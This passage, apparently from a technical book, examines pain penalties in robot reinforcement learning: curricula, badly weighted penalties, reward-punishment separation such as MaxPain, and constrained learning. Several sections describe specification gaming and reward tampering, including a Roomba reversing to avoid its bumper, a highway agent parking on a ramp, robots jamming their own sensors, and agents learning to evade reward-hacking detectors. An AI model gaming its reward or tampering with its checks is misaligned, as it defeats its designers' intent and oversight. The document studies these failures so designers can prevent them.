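A curriculum starts training with easy conditions or small penalties and makes them stricter later. Curricula had already helped in simulated walking before Watanabe and colleagues applied one to aibo. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 contest in which more than 425 teams competed to make a simulated person with a prosthetic leg walk at requested speeds. The winning team used a curriculum because learners that started from scratch at low speeds developed poor gaits. They walked sideways or dragged a leg, and tended to fall when the requested speed changed.

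These learners also got stuck, but in bad gaits rather than in standing still. In the final round, each step earned a reward of 10, minus the squared speed error and a small penalty for muscle effort. At a requested speed of 1.25 metres per second, a figure that stood still lost about 1.6 per step, while the effort penalty for all 19 muscles could never exceed 0.019. Walking well therefore earned clearly more than standing still, but several bad gaits earned nearly as much as a good one.

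If a curriculum begins with small penalties, the task reward determines which early attempts score better, so the robot keeps trying until it has learned to walk. When the penalty later rises, the robot can modify its gait to put its feet down more softly and still earn the tracking reward, whereas a beginner can usually reduce the penalty only by moving less.

Raising the penalty is still risky. Suppose aibo's foot speed is 0.27 metres per second when the strict stage begins, halfway between the loud and quiet gaits. If the averages are ordinary speeds, the new penalty is 25 × 0.27², or about 1.8 per step, which leaves at most 0.2 of the tracking reward. A robot that stood still when commanded to walk ahead at 0.3 metres per second would earn 1.22. The robot would therefore earn more by standing until its steps became softer, and the version without foot switches did stop walking during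 this stage. A gradual increase, like the one Hu and colleagues used for their quiet humanoid, gives the gait time to adapt to each small rise.

The designer also has to decide when to raise the penalty. A penalty that rises after a fixed amount of training may rise before a slow learner can walk. Watanabe and colleagues avoided this by waiting until the robot tracked its commands well. A robot that never reaches the required score never gets to the strict stage, but the engineer can at least tell that the problem began before the strict penalty applied.

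Another option is to leave the penalties alone and add a temporary reward. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* describes legged robots that received their task reward only at the end of an episode. Early in training, they also earned a reward for moving towards the target, which ended once the task reward reached half of its maximum. The robots also incurred a small permanent penalty whenever they moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. Unlike the temporary reward, this penalty lowers the return from standing still under the final reward function, so it can help even when inaction would otherwise have the highest return.

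### When the final weights are wrong

A curriculum can't fix a penalty whose final value is wrong. If the averages are ordinary speeds, doubling aibo's strict weight to 50 would raise the penalty for the quiet gait to 0.76 per step. At a commanded speed of 0.3 metres per second, walking earns only 0.78 more than standing. A curriculum that ended at that weight would teach the robot to walk and then remove nearly all the benefit of walking, unless the robot found an even softer gait. Similarly, if waiting is Pepper's best choice at a penalty of 1, it remains the best choice however slowly the penalty reaches that value.

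A curriculum can hide badly set weights. If the second reading of aibo's numbers is correct, the robot kept walking under a reward that favoured standing still, because it had learned to walk earlier and training stopped before its behaviour changed. An engineer who saw it walk would conclude that the weights were fine. If training later resumed with the same weights, perhaps to adapt the robot to a new floor, it could gradually stop walking, and the engineer would probably blame the floor.

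## Can a robot avoid the signal without avoiding the harm?

A robot can avoid penalties by standing still, or by continuing to cause harm in a way that no sensor registers. The reward function subtracts a penalty only when a sensor or formula registers something, so a robot that dents a door undetected gets the same return as if it had missed the door.

### A vacuum cleaner that drove backwards

A Twitter user reported connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, so that it would learn to get around without bumping into things. The robot earned reward for speed and lost reward when its bumper sensors registered a hit. A Roomba's bumper covers only its front half, and the robot learned to drive backwards.

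The Roomba anecdote is a few sentences long and includes no measurements, so it can't show how common the problem is. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a list of about 60 similar cases, including the Roomba. They define specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call it reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues blame the objective, not the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do.

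The arithmetic behind the Roomba's choice is simple. Suppose that a trip earns 1 for speed, that the robot bumps into something on 10 percent of trips in either direction, and that a registered bump costs 5. Driving forwards then loses 0.5 on average, and driving backwards loses nothing, though the collisions are the same. The robot would still prefer reversing if it were much worse at it:

| Direction | Chance of a bump | Return the robot gets | Return if every bump counted |
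|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Backwards | 30% | 1 | −0.5 |

A larger penalty makes this worse. With a penalty of 50 per bump, driving forwards returns −4 while driving backwards still returns 1. The speed reward discourages some collisions, since a robot stuck against a wall earns no speed reward, but a glancing blow hardly slows the robot down.

The last two columns of the table rank the directions in opposite orders. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses this kind of reversal as a test for an imaginary robot that chooses which rooms to clean. A simplified reward can mislead the robot exactly when that reward ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward. A designer can test a pain penalty in the same way, by looking for two behaviours where the more harmful one gets the higher return.

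### Joints that no penalty covers

A missing penalty term has the same effect as a missing sensor. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid using penalty settings for rough ground taken from another robot. That robot turns with its hips, so the settings had no penalty for twisting the waist. Bora's humanoid walked with its waist at the 45-degree limit on every step.

The twisted policy earned a reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8 percent of cases, while the corrected policy earned 25.7 and fell in 5.3 percent, so the problem was not visible in the logged results. The twist may have helped with balance. But a joint constantly pressing against its stop is the harm that Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues designed their penalty for NAO's arm to prevent, and the reward here did not account for it.

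Bora explains that the joint turned all the way to its limit because the reward had no term for its angle. Without one, even a tiny side benefit of turning a joint determines where it ends up. If twisting the waist improves the return by 0.1 per radian and there is no penalty, the best angle is the limit, 0.79 radians. Subtracting 0.1 times the square of the angle lowers the best angle to 0.5 radians, and raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers it to 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. Bora eventually gave the waist a target angle and rewarded the robot for matching it.

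### Proxies and thresholds

Even where a penalty applies, its formula may measure the wrong thing. The formulas for Olaf and aibo use foot speed instead of sound. A foot that lands at the same speed on carpet and on floorboards brings the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't encourage softer steps on the boards. Olaf's noise term also counts only vertical speed, so scraping a foot along the floor would not increase it, though Olaf also had to imitate animated steps, which probably ruled out shuffling. Force is an imperfect proxy for sound too, since the QuietWalk robot's noise still varied widely with its shoes and the floor.

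Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that earned reward without doing its task. The arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

Small harms can also go almost unpenalized when the reward formula is nearly flat around zero error. Bora rewarded his humanoid for matching a commanded speed with the common formula exp(−error²/0.25). When the command is to stand still, a robot that drifts at 0.2 metres per second still gets 85 percent of the reward, and one that drifts at 0.05 gets 99 percent, although it moves 3 metres in a minute. The humanoid crept forward whenever it was supposed to stand. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 times the drift speed. At 0.05 metres per second, this takes away 0.075, compared with 0.01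 under the original formula. The drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

Designers often deliberately make pain penalties small or zero for light forces. The penalty that began at 50 newtons for an arm pushing a block does not apply to a push of 49 newtons, however long it lasts. Under the formula that Huang and colleagues wrote for the Shadow Hand, a single blow of 5 newtons receives the same penalty as about 210 taps of half a newton. This is reasonable if light taps do no damage, but if repeated taps wear out the tendons, the hand could learn to tap in a way that incurs little penalty and still ruins them.

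### Sensors that register harm where there is none

The opposite error is a penalty for something harmless. *Roomba with stuck bumper sensor* (2010) describes a Roomba that kept backing up because lint had blocked the light beam inside its bumper, which made the sensor register hits that never happened. In *my robot vacuum cleaner is afraid of sunshine* (2021), a cheap robot vacuum stopped in a patch of sunlight with a cliff warning and didn't move until its owner nudged it into the shade.

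Both machines followed programmed reactions and learned nothing. If a learning robot received penalties from the same sensors, it would learn to leave bright patches uncleaned, because the cliff alarm goes off only in sunlight. A permanently stuck bumper sensor would give the same penalty at every step, whatever the robot did, so real collisions would no longer affect the reward. As with any steady loss, the robot would then have a reason to end the task early if it could, for example by driving off a step.

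Simulators have false readings too, which is why Müller and colleagues capped Olaf's noise term.

### Do better learners find more gaps?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the best-known early experiments on this question. They built nine faulty reward functions in four simulated settings, none of which involved a robot body: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some of the faulty rewards gave the right concerns the wrong weights. Others replaced one measure with another, or measured the right thing in only part of the system, as the Roomba's bumper does. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one. To vary the agents' ability, they changed the size of the neural networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand.

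With five of the nine rewards, the true score fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, the agent drove a car that had to join a highway. The true aim was a short average commute, but the agent earned reward for a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, which can earn more reward. Suppose twenty cars all slow to 18 metres per second for the merge, so the average is 18. If one car instead waits forever and the other nineteen drive at 20, the average is 19.

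Longer training and finer control of the car's acceleration also lowered the true score in the tasks where Pan and colleagues tried them. The faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of the tasks. Checking that foot speed and noise generally rise together therefore doesn't rule out a gait in which they don't.

Four of the nine faulty rewards did no such damage, and better agents in the Atari game also scored higher on the true reward. The experiments support the claim that more capable learners often exploit a faulty reward more, but how often depends on the fault.

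Later work has moved closer to robots. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, four of which were simulated bodies that run or hop. They built six automatic detectors for reward hacking and tested them on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled. Of the episodes the detectors flagged, 78.4 percent were real cases, and the detectors caught 81.7 percent of all real cases. In controlled tests, countermeasures cut the frequency of reward hacking by up to 54.6 percent but lowered performance by 9.1 percent. The researchers expect worse results in practice.

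Two of the six detectors compare the reward with a separate measure of the true objective, which for the simulated bodies was energy efficiency. An engineer whose only measure of collisions is the front bumper can't use these two on a pain signal, because there is no separate measure to compare it with.

Bora's work on a humanoid adds concrete examples of faults in a robot's body, but he studied only one simulated robot and did not set out to vary its ability. So there is still little direct evidence on whether more capable robots evade pain penalties more often.

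### Tampering with the signal

Unlike the Roomba, which left its bumper alone, a robot that jammed its own bumper would be interfering with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering. An agent might alter the reward function, for example by rewriting the program that subtracts the penalty, or it might feed that program false information. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells a hypothetical case from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its cameras.

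The line between tampering and ordinary gaming is a little blurred. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, and no designer objects to that. Everitt and colleagues count a change in how readings relate to the world as tampering only when it goes beyond the range the designer intended. By that standard, the Roomba was probably gaming its reward, because its bumper responded to frontal hits as it always had.

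A policy that only moves the joints of a simulated body has no obvious way to reach the program that calculates its reward. A robot that keeps learning on real hardware could interfere with its penalty signal more easily, because it can rub, cover or break its own sensors. It could do this without planning to. If a movement happened to loosen a pressure sensor, later penalties would shrink, and training would favour that movement.

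Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less to gain from spoiling a sensor if it needs the same readings for its task. This deterrent is missing when the sensor is used only for the penalty. That is a reason to give pain readings to the policy as well as to the reward function, as Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues did in one version of their experiment.

They also propose rewards that depend on the whole history of what the agent did and observed, so that it could lose reward later for having covered a camera. They call this conceptually simple but perhaps impractical. Another proposal is to base the reward on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world, so that a robot with a jammed bumper would still lose reward if its estimate included a collision. That works only if the reward function can interpret the estimate correctly. In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and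 colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning agents were mostly not capable of serious tampering, but that they expected such tampering to become more common as agents improved.

### Would better sensors and tests close the gap?

An engineer could reply that the Roomba only needed a rear bumper. With one, reversing would return −0.5 in the example above, and the robot would drive forwards. Anyone who watched it for ten minutes would also have noticed the problem.

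Decent evidence supports this reply. Microphone measurements showed that Olaf and aibo had become quieter, so foot speed was a good enough proxy for noise where the researchers tested it. Faults are also often easy to repair once someone notices them. Bora fixed the waist and the drift with one extra term each.

But better sensing helps only if the reward function uses it. Pan and colleagues gave the agent in their epidemic simulation more accurate information about infections, and its true score fell slightly because the faulty reward still left out the political downside of restrictions. A better camera would likewise help a Roomba steer, but the robot would still lose no reward for backing into things.

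Tests can also mislead if every robot is pushed at the same point in its stride. This happened when Bora pushed his simulated humanoids to see how easily they fell, because they had all started walking at the same moment. After a push of 0.5 metres per second from one side, 88 percent fell, compared with 50 percent after a push of 2 metres per second from the same side. When he varied the timing and pooled four directions, 3 percent of the walking robots fell after the weak push and 47 percent after the strong one. Testing more robots with the original timing would have reduced the random error but left the bias in place.

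A humanoid was supposed to learn to lift one leg, but an average error hid its failure. Training increased the target lift whenever the error, averaged over joints and time, was below 0.25 radians. The logged error was 0.06 to 0.07, so the program raised the difficulty at every check. Meanwhile, the robot kept both feet on the ground, and the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees.

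Training on a physical robot avoids simulator errors, but the designer can still make mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying fault was a false assumption about the world, and that designers also make such assumptions about real settings, often without noticing. Tests in a lab with one kind of floor, for instance, won't show that a gait is loud on another.

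Collecting more data from the trained robot may not reveal the fault either. In a grid world from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a robot should visit every tomato plant, but a faulty reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler. One method used the robot's own runs to correct the reward function. Those runs stayed near the sprinkler, and the corrected function still gave the robot no incentive to explore the tomatoes in the top half of the grid. Similarly, a Roomba that always reverses produces a long record with no registered bumps.

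The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. For the Roomba, that could mean a ceiling camera that counts collisions from any direction. Adding the camera's count to the reward would penalize rear collisions too, but it would leave no independent check on what the camera misses. Pan and colleagues raise the same concern about automatic detectors, warning that an agent would learn to evade a detector if its output were used in training. The detectors they tested compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy, and each scored under 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing scores 50.

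## Should pain be kept separate from reward, as it may be in animals?

Almost all the robots described so far learn from one number, the task reward minus the penalties. Animals may learn from reward and punishment separately. According to the brain research that Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues review, learning from reward relies more on regions such as the striatum and the amygdala, and learning from punishment more on the insula. An engineer could copy this by giving a robot one system that learns about reward, another that learns about harm, and a rule for combining the two.

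Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, introduced MaxPain, an algorithm that keeps reward and punishment separate. They concede that the brain may do so partly because it has trouble representing negative quantities. A neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second. Computers store negative numbers as easily as positive ones, so the case for separation in robots has to rest on its benefits for learning, not on the fact that animals have two systems.

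### Why the strength of pain varies

Seymour (2019) argues in *Pain* that pain is a precise signal for directing behaviour away from harm in both the short and the long term. People feel the same injury differently depending on what they expect and what they are trying to do, which can make pain seem an unreliable gauge of damage. On this view, pain ought to vary with circumstances because the best response to an injury does too.

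A fixed penalty responds only to what its formula measures. The formula that Huang and colleagues wrote for the Shadow Hand assigns the same penalty to a given blow whether the finger is sound or already cracked. Designers can make a formula account for some circumstances, as Olaf's designers did when they made the heat penalty stricter near the temperature limit, but they have to foresee which circumstances will matter.

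Predicting reward and damage separately makes it easier to change how much damage counts. Suppose a robot has learned that one route brings a task reward of 1 and damage of 0.2, and that another brings 0.8 and 0.05. If damage has a weight of 1, subtracting it from the reward gives totals of 0.8 and 0.75, and the robot takes the first route. If a finger then cracks and the weight doubles, the totals become 0.6 and 0.7, and the robot can switch routes at once. A robot that had learned only the original totals would need new trials to learn that the second route is now better.

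### How MaxPain chooses an action

MaxPain goes further than keeping two sets of records, because it makes different assumptions about the future for reward and for pain. It works in four steps:

1. The program splits each reward into a positive part, r⁺, and a negative part, r⁻. Reaching a goal might give 1 and 0, and hitting a wall 0 and −0.1.
2. One learner predicts future reward, assuming that the robot will make the most rewarding choice at every later step: reward value = r⁺ + γ × (highest reward value among the next actions).
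3. Another learner predicts future punishment, assuming that the robot will make the most painful choice at every later step: pain value = r⁻ + γ × (lowest pain value among the next actions).
4. A mixing rule scales the two predictions and combines them to choose an action.

For example, suppose a robot near a hot stove receives a penalty of 10 for touching it, which also ends the attempt, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Q-learning with a single sum values each step by the best move that can follow it, so stepping up beside the stove carries no predicted loss. MaxPain's pain value for the same step is based on the worst next move, which is touching the stove, so it is 0.9 × −10 = −9.

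The difference matters while the robot is still exploring. If it moves at random 10 percent of the time, and one random move in four hits the stove, each step beside the stove brings an average penalty of 0.25. The best-case prediction leaves out this penalty. Elfwing and Seymour say they chose their design because learning the best case doesn't always produce the safest behaviour.

However, the pain value stays at −9 even after the robot has learned never to touch the stove. A robot hand that has to press a block would have a similar problem. The worst thing it can do near the block is hit it hard, so the pain value there stays low however gently the hand has learned to press. Whether the hand presses at all then depends on the mixing rule.

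Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference*, use a rule taken from a 2021 navigation study. The robot has a reward-seeking policy and a punishment-avoiding policy, and it follows the reward-seeking one with probability

w = e^(βV⁺) / (e^(βV⁺) + e^(−βV⁻))

V⁺ is the predicted reward, V⁻ is the predicted punishment (zero or negative), and β sets how sharply the rule responds to the difference in their sizes. With β at 5 and a predicted reward of 0.5, a predicted punishment of −0.1 gives w = 0.88, so the robot mostly seeks reward. If the predicted punishment is −0.9, w falls to 0.12 and the robot mostly avoids punishment.

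If the designer makes every penalty ten times larger, −0.1 becomes −1, and w drops from 0.88 to 0.08. Takahashi and colleagues warn that one policy may drop out altogether when rewards and punishments differ greatly in scale, and they add another term to the training to counter this. The designer therefore still has to decide how to weigh harm against work, but separation moves part of that decision from the reward function to the mixing rule.

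Their study also suggests an advantage of separation unrelated to brains. In their learning rule, an error of a given size changes a prediction more when the prediction is already close to its best possible value. They compare this to the Weber–Fechner law, by which people notice a small change more easily against a weak background. The rule requires that best possible value, which an engineer usually can't state for a sum of reward and punishment. For punishment alone it is 0, so the learner keeps reducing even small remaining penalties. In simulations and on a real robot that turned a valve, the rule sped up early learning and kept reducing punishment later. These experiments support the learning rule, but they are weaker evidence for separation itself.

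A robot could also switch between systems instead of mixing them. Piccolo, Dalla Libera and colleagues, in *Pain and Self-Preservation in Autonomous Robots*, simulated a prey animal with an innate escape response, learned habits and a planner. The innate response takes over when pain is both strong and much worse than expected, habits control behavior when events are predictable, and the planner takes over when surprises are frequent. The prey escaped reliably, and in some situations the three systems together did better than one or two. But every reward in the simulation was zero or negative, so the prey never had to weigh pain against a positive reward.

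### Results from robot mazes

Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, credit MaxPain and its successors with faster early learning and safer exploration, especially in robot navigation. They see a weakness in the earlier versions, where the two learners develop independently and only the mixing rule combines them, so knowledge of danger can't influence what the reward learner comes to value.

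Their own algorithm, klDMP, lets each policy shape the other during learning. The reward-seeking policy chooses an action with a probability proportional to

(pain-avoiding policy's probability for that action) × e^(η × reward value)

A smaller η gives the pain-avoiding policy more influence over the reward-seeking policy. Suppose the pain-avoiding policy takes a wide turn 90 percent of the time and a shortcut 10 percent, and the reward values are 0.5 for the wide turn and 0.7 for the shortcut. With η at 5, the reward-seeking policy takes the wide turn 77 percent of the time. With η at 20, it does so 14 percent of the time.

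Wang and Uchibe tested this on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, in three mazes. It earned 5 for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for a collision. They compared four methods over five runs each:

| Method | Reward and punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, a standard learner | One sum | Longest paths, most collisions |
| SQL, which averages over possible actions | One sum | Far fewer collisions, but long paths |
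| softDMP | Separate | Collisions fell quickly at first; efficient paths, but uneven safety in the hardest maze |
| klDMP | Separate, with each policy shaping the other | Slightly slower start; efficient paths and steadier safety |

The gap between DQN and SQL shows that a learner can become much safer without separating pain from reward. Wang and Uchibe also tuned klDMP for these tests but took the settings for SQL and softDMP from earlier work. The learners that add pain and reward into one sum received the same collision penalty of 0.5 as the others. A larger penalty might have made them safer too, so the comparison doesn't show whether separation does anything that a better-weighted penalty would not.

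The mazes did expose a practical problem with learning about pain separately. A robot that avoids harm well collects few painful experiences, so its pain learner runs short of data. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024), which introduced softDMP, addresses this with two stores of experience. A classifier compares how likely a "pain-seeking" policy and the goal-reaching policy would have been to take the action, and uses the answer to sort it into the store for punishment or the one for reward. (The robot doesn't act on the pain-seeking policy; the algorithm uses it to learn what to avoid.)

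In a grid world with three rooms, Wang and Uchibe found that separate stores sped up learning and reduced collisions. With a single store and strong coupling between the policies, the agents often reverted to risky shortcuts. The coupling also let the reward-seeking policy become confident too soon in early training, which stopped information about punishments from spreading through the pain learner's predictions. Mixing 30 to 60 percent purely random choice into each policy's influence on the other fixed this.

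### How strong should an urge to withdraw be?

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, keep the single sum and add a fear system on top of it. An ordinary learner predicts the total of reward and punishment for each action. Next to it, a second learner predicts only the punishment to expect in each place, and this prediction strengthens a built-in urge to withdraw. Psychologists call such a response Pavlovian, because it follows from the situation and not from what the action achieves. For a withdrawal action,

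preference = (1 − ω) × learned value + ω × fear

and for any other action the fear term is absent. Suppose going forward has a learned value of 0.4, withdrawing has 0.1, and fear is 0.5. With ω at 0.1, the preferences are 0.36 for going forward and 0.14 for withdrawing. With ω at 0.5, they are 0.20 and 0.30, so the agent probably backs off.

The researchers tried fixed values of ω in a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 on painful squares. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent with ω at 0.5 suffered less pain than one with no fear but took more steps to reach the goal. With ω at 0.9, the agent kept away from the goal for so long that it ended up with more pain as well as more steps.

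They then let ω vary with surprise. The agent keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors and multiplies it by 6.5 to get ω, which is capped at 1. An average error of 0.15 gives an ω of almost 1, and an average error of 0.06 gives 0.39. The agent is cautious in an unfamiliar place and becomes less so as its predictions improve. This agent was almost as safe as the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 and considerably faster. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because one move in ten went wrong at random, which kept producing prediction errors.

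This is a promising way to decide when to relax a penalty, since it needs no timetable. But the researchers gave the agent an advantage by producing its "innate" withdrawal actions through earlier training in the same maze, with only the punishments present. A robot designer would have to find equally suitable reflexes for places the robot has never been.

To see whether people adjust their fear in a similar way, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues put 28 volunteers in virtual reality. In each of 240 trials, one of four kinds of jellyfish changed colour, and the volunteer had 2.5 seconds to touch it or pull back. Some outcomes brought a painful electric shock. In the first half of the trials, two kinds led to a shock half the time whatever the volunteer did. In the second half, the right choice avoided a shock 80 percent of the time for all four kinds. If fear depends on uncertainty, the urge to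 pull back should have weakened once every jellyfish became controllable.

The volunteers learned the task, receiving 89 shocks on average, compared with about 120 expected from guessing. Simple measures of their choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant sign of the predicted change. The support comes from mathematical modelling, where a model with flexible fear fit the data better than one with fixed fear. Including a general leaning towards approach or withdrawal, unrelated to fear, improved the fit more. Uncertainty also only fell during the session, so a decline in fear from practice alone could look the same. The researchers call for a version of the task in which some outcomes become less certain.

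The doctoral thesis *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025), which includes this study, treats the errors caused by an innate urge as a flaw to remove. It proposes how the brain's dopamine system could combine several learned values optimally, at least in a restricted class of problems. It also shows a simulated agent adapting quickly when its priorities change, the same advantage that the robot with the cracked finger had.

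The thesis also models an animal that can't tell directly how badly it is injured. The animal may benefit from probing the injury, even though this hurts, because the pain is informative. If it avoids probing, it learns less and may keep behaving as though it were injured, much like the hot stove effect. A fixed penalty on painful contact would discourage a robot from probing in the same way. Mahajan proposes that robots learn what a familiar movement normally feels like and treat departures from it as signs of a fault. He demonstrated this on pick-and-place movements.

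### Pain as information

A robot can also receive a damage signal without losing any reward for it, as NAO's simulated arm did in one version of the experiment by Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues. They ran every version from ten random starting points and compared the totals over 20 rounds of training with those of an arm that received only the reward for reaching the target:

| Version | Positioning error during training | Closeness to the joint stops during training |
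|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 44% more | 50% more |
| Extra input | 1% less | 3% less |
| Penalty and extra input | 19% more | 27% more |

The penalty made the arm learn more slowly and spend more of its training near the stops, which the penalty was meant to prevent. The small gains from the extra input could be due to chance. After training, no version differed reliably from the arm with reward alone. But the arm with the extra input registered 36 percent less of the damage signal than the arm with the penalty, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

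Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that adding penalties to rewards loses information. If a reward of 100 arrives together with a penalty of 90, the learner gets 10, as if it had earned a small reward and no penalty. Information can be lost this way in principle, but the example doesn't fit their own robot arm well. Their penalty worked best with a reward of 10 and a maximum penalty of 0.1. At those settings, a total of 9.9 could only mean that the arm had reached its target with its joints at their stops.

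Their learning method may partly explain this. It changes the policy only when an outcome is better than predicted, so a penalty never pushes the policy directly away from a bad action. The penalty can only lower the critic's predictions, and then a small move away from a stop may count as a success even if it brings the hand no closer to the target. A method that also learns from bad outcomes might cope better with the same penalty.

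*The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, a follow-up by Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, tested four shapes of penalty: one that applied only at the stop, one that grew linearly, and two that followed steeper or gentler curves. Learning was again slower with a penalty. The arm's total error over 100 test reaches was also averaged across all 32 combinations of settings left at the end of an automated search. With the linear shape, the average was 7.4 metres for the penalty and 4.7 for the extra input. With the gentler curve, the penalty did slightly better, at 4.9 metres against 5.8. The best settings gave totals between 1.4 and 1.6 metres in both versions, so the penalty mostly made good settings harder to find.

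Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2009 reaching study by Tamosiunaite and colleagues in which a penalty at the joint limits sped up a robot arm's learning and worked over a wider range of settings. That arm also earned reward for getting closer to the target, so it had guidance before its first success.

The extra input gives the robot information about damage but no reason to avoid it. This limitation is easy to miss in this task because the task reward alone gives the arm some reason to move away from its own stop, since pushing against it wastes time the arm could spend reaching. Most damage doesn't waste time in this way. A hand that slams into a block may finish sooner than one that presses gently, so preventing that kind of damage still requires a penalty or a limit.

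### Constant pain as a spur to explore

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) built agents that estimate the probability that they are in pain, multiply it by a weight, and subtract the result from a single reward sum. The agents search for food in a grid of 49 squares that contains nothing harmful. In the "normal" version, an agent's pain estimate responds to whether its recent rewards were good or bad. In the "chronic" version, the agent mostly expects pain to continue.

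In one test, the food moved to another corner after every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step lifetime. The best agent without pain spent 1,587 steps at the food, compared with 3,102 for the best agent with normal pain and 4,143 for the best with chronic pain. These agents received reward only for food, not for doing better than expected.

The settings of the chronic version help explain its success. The chance of a good or bad observation is the same whether or not the agent is in pain, so nothing it observes can change its estimated probability of being in pain, which stays at about 0.78. After weighting, this takes 0.7 from the reward at every step. Food is worth 0.7, so the agent earns 0 when it is at the food and −0.7 everywhere else.

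Because the task can't end early, this constant doesn't change the best policy, but it affects exploration in the opposite way to learned fear. If the agent's predictions start at 0, every square it visits without finding food turns out worse than expected, so the squares it hasn't tried look better by comparison. When the food moves, the agent quickly loses its preference for the old corner.

These results show that pain can be useful when it is combined with reward in a single sum, but they provide little evidence about avoiding damage. The chronic agent found the most food even though its total pain exceeded its total reward over its lifetime, so a high score does not require more reward than pain.

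### What a single sum makes clear

The strongest argument for combining pain and reward in one sum is that it defines a best policy, against which an engineer can check what the robot has learned. With two systems and a mixing rule, the resulting behaviour may not be the best under any stated objective. Suppose a chair blocks the way, and the reward-seeking policy would pass it on the left while the pain-avoiding policy would pass it on the right. Either would get the robot past, but a robot that picks between them afresh at every step could keep switching direction in front of the chair.

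Adding pain and reward into one sum is also simpler to build and tune, and it may be enough. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary learner that is more sensitive to punishment might behave much like theirs, and they don't claim that a separate fear system is necessary.

Their reply concerns harms that later gains can't make up for. In one of their simulated mazes, the left arm holds a reward of 0.1, and the right arm holds a reward of 1 behind a painful patch that carries a penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right arm is worth slightly more, and an agent without fear visited both about equally. The stronger an agent's fear, the more often it chose the left. If pain and reward are added into a single total, this behavior wastes reward, but Mahajan, Tong and colleagues see it as the purpose of the fear system, which keeps a memory of punishment that no reward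 can erase and so discourages the agent from accumulating large losses.

Which side is right depends on whether 0.5 accurately reflects how bad the damage is. If it does, the fearful agent is giving up a worthwhile reward. If the patch might break the robot before it ever reaches the goal, 0.5 is too low, but a designer could also correct that while keeping pain and reward in a single sum. Separating them is most useful when nobody yet knows how bad the damage is and the robot would have to suffer it to find out.

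Even then, a separate pain system does not guarantee that a robot will avoid failures. Wang and Uchibe contrast their reward-punishment approach with methods that impose explicit constraints meant to prevent failures. Their learner has to fail sometimes in order to learn.

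## What can replace a fixed penalty weight?

A designer who can't say how many finished jobs one bump is worth may still know how many bumps an hour are acceptable. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets that number as a limit, and the training program searches for the best way to do the task within it. A designer can also let the user adjust the weight, let the robot learn what counts as harm, or have the robot treat the written penalty as evidence of what the designer wanted.

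### A limit in place of a weight

A constrained learner keeps the harm, or cost, separate from the task reward and solves this problem:

maximise average task return, subject to average cost ≤ limit

One common method still subtracts a penalty, but the program changes the weight after every round of training:

new weight = old weight + step size × (measured cost − limit)

Suppose the limit is 2 bumps an hour and the step size is 0.1. If the robot has 5 bumps an hour, the penalty weight rises by 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. If it later has only 1, the weight falls by 0.1. If an update would make the weight negative, the program sets it to 0. Mathematicians call a weight of this kind a Lagrange multiplier.

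In the earlier example of a robot that fetches a cup, the short route leads to 10 bumps in 100 trips and the detour to 1. The robot takes the detour once the penalty weight exceeds about 2.2. If the designer allows 5 bumps in 100 trips, the weight rises whenever the robot takes the short route and falls whenever it takes the detour, so it stays near 2.2. The robot then takes the short route on about 44 percent of trips and has exactly as many bumps as the limit allows. A designer who wants the detour every time has to set a stricter limit.

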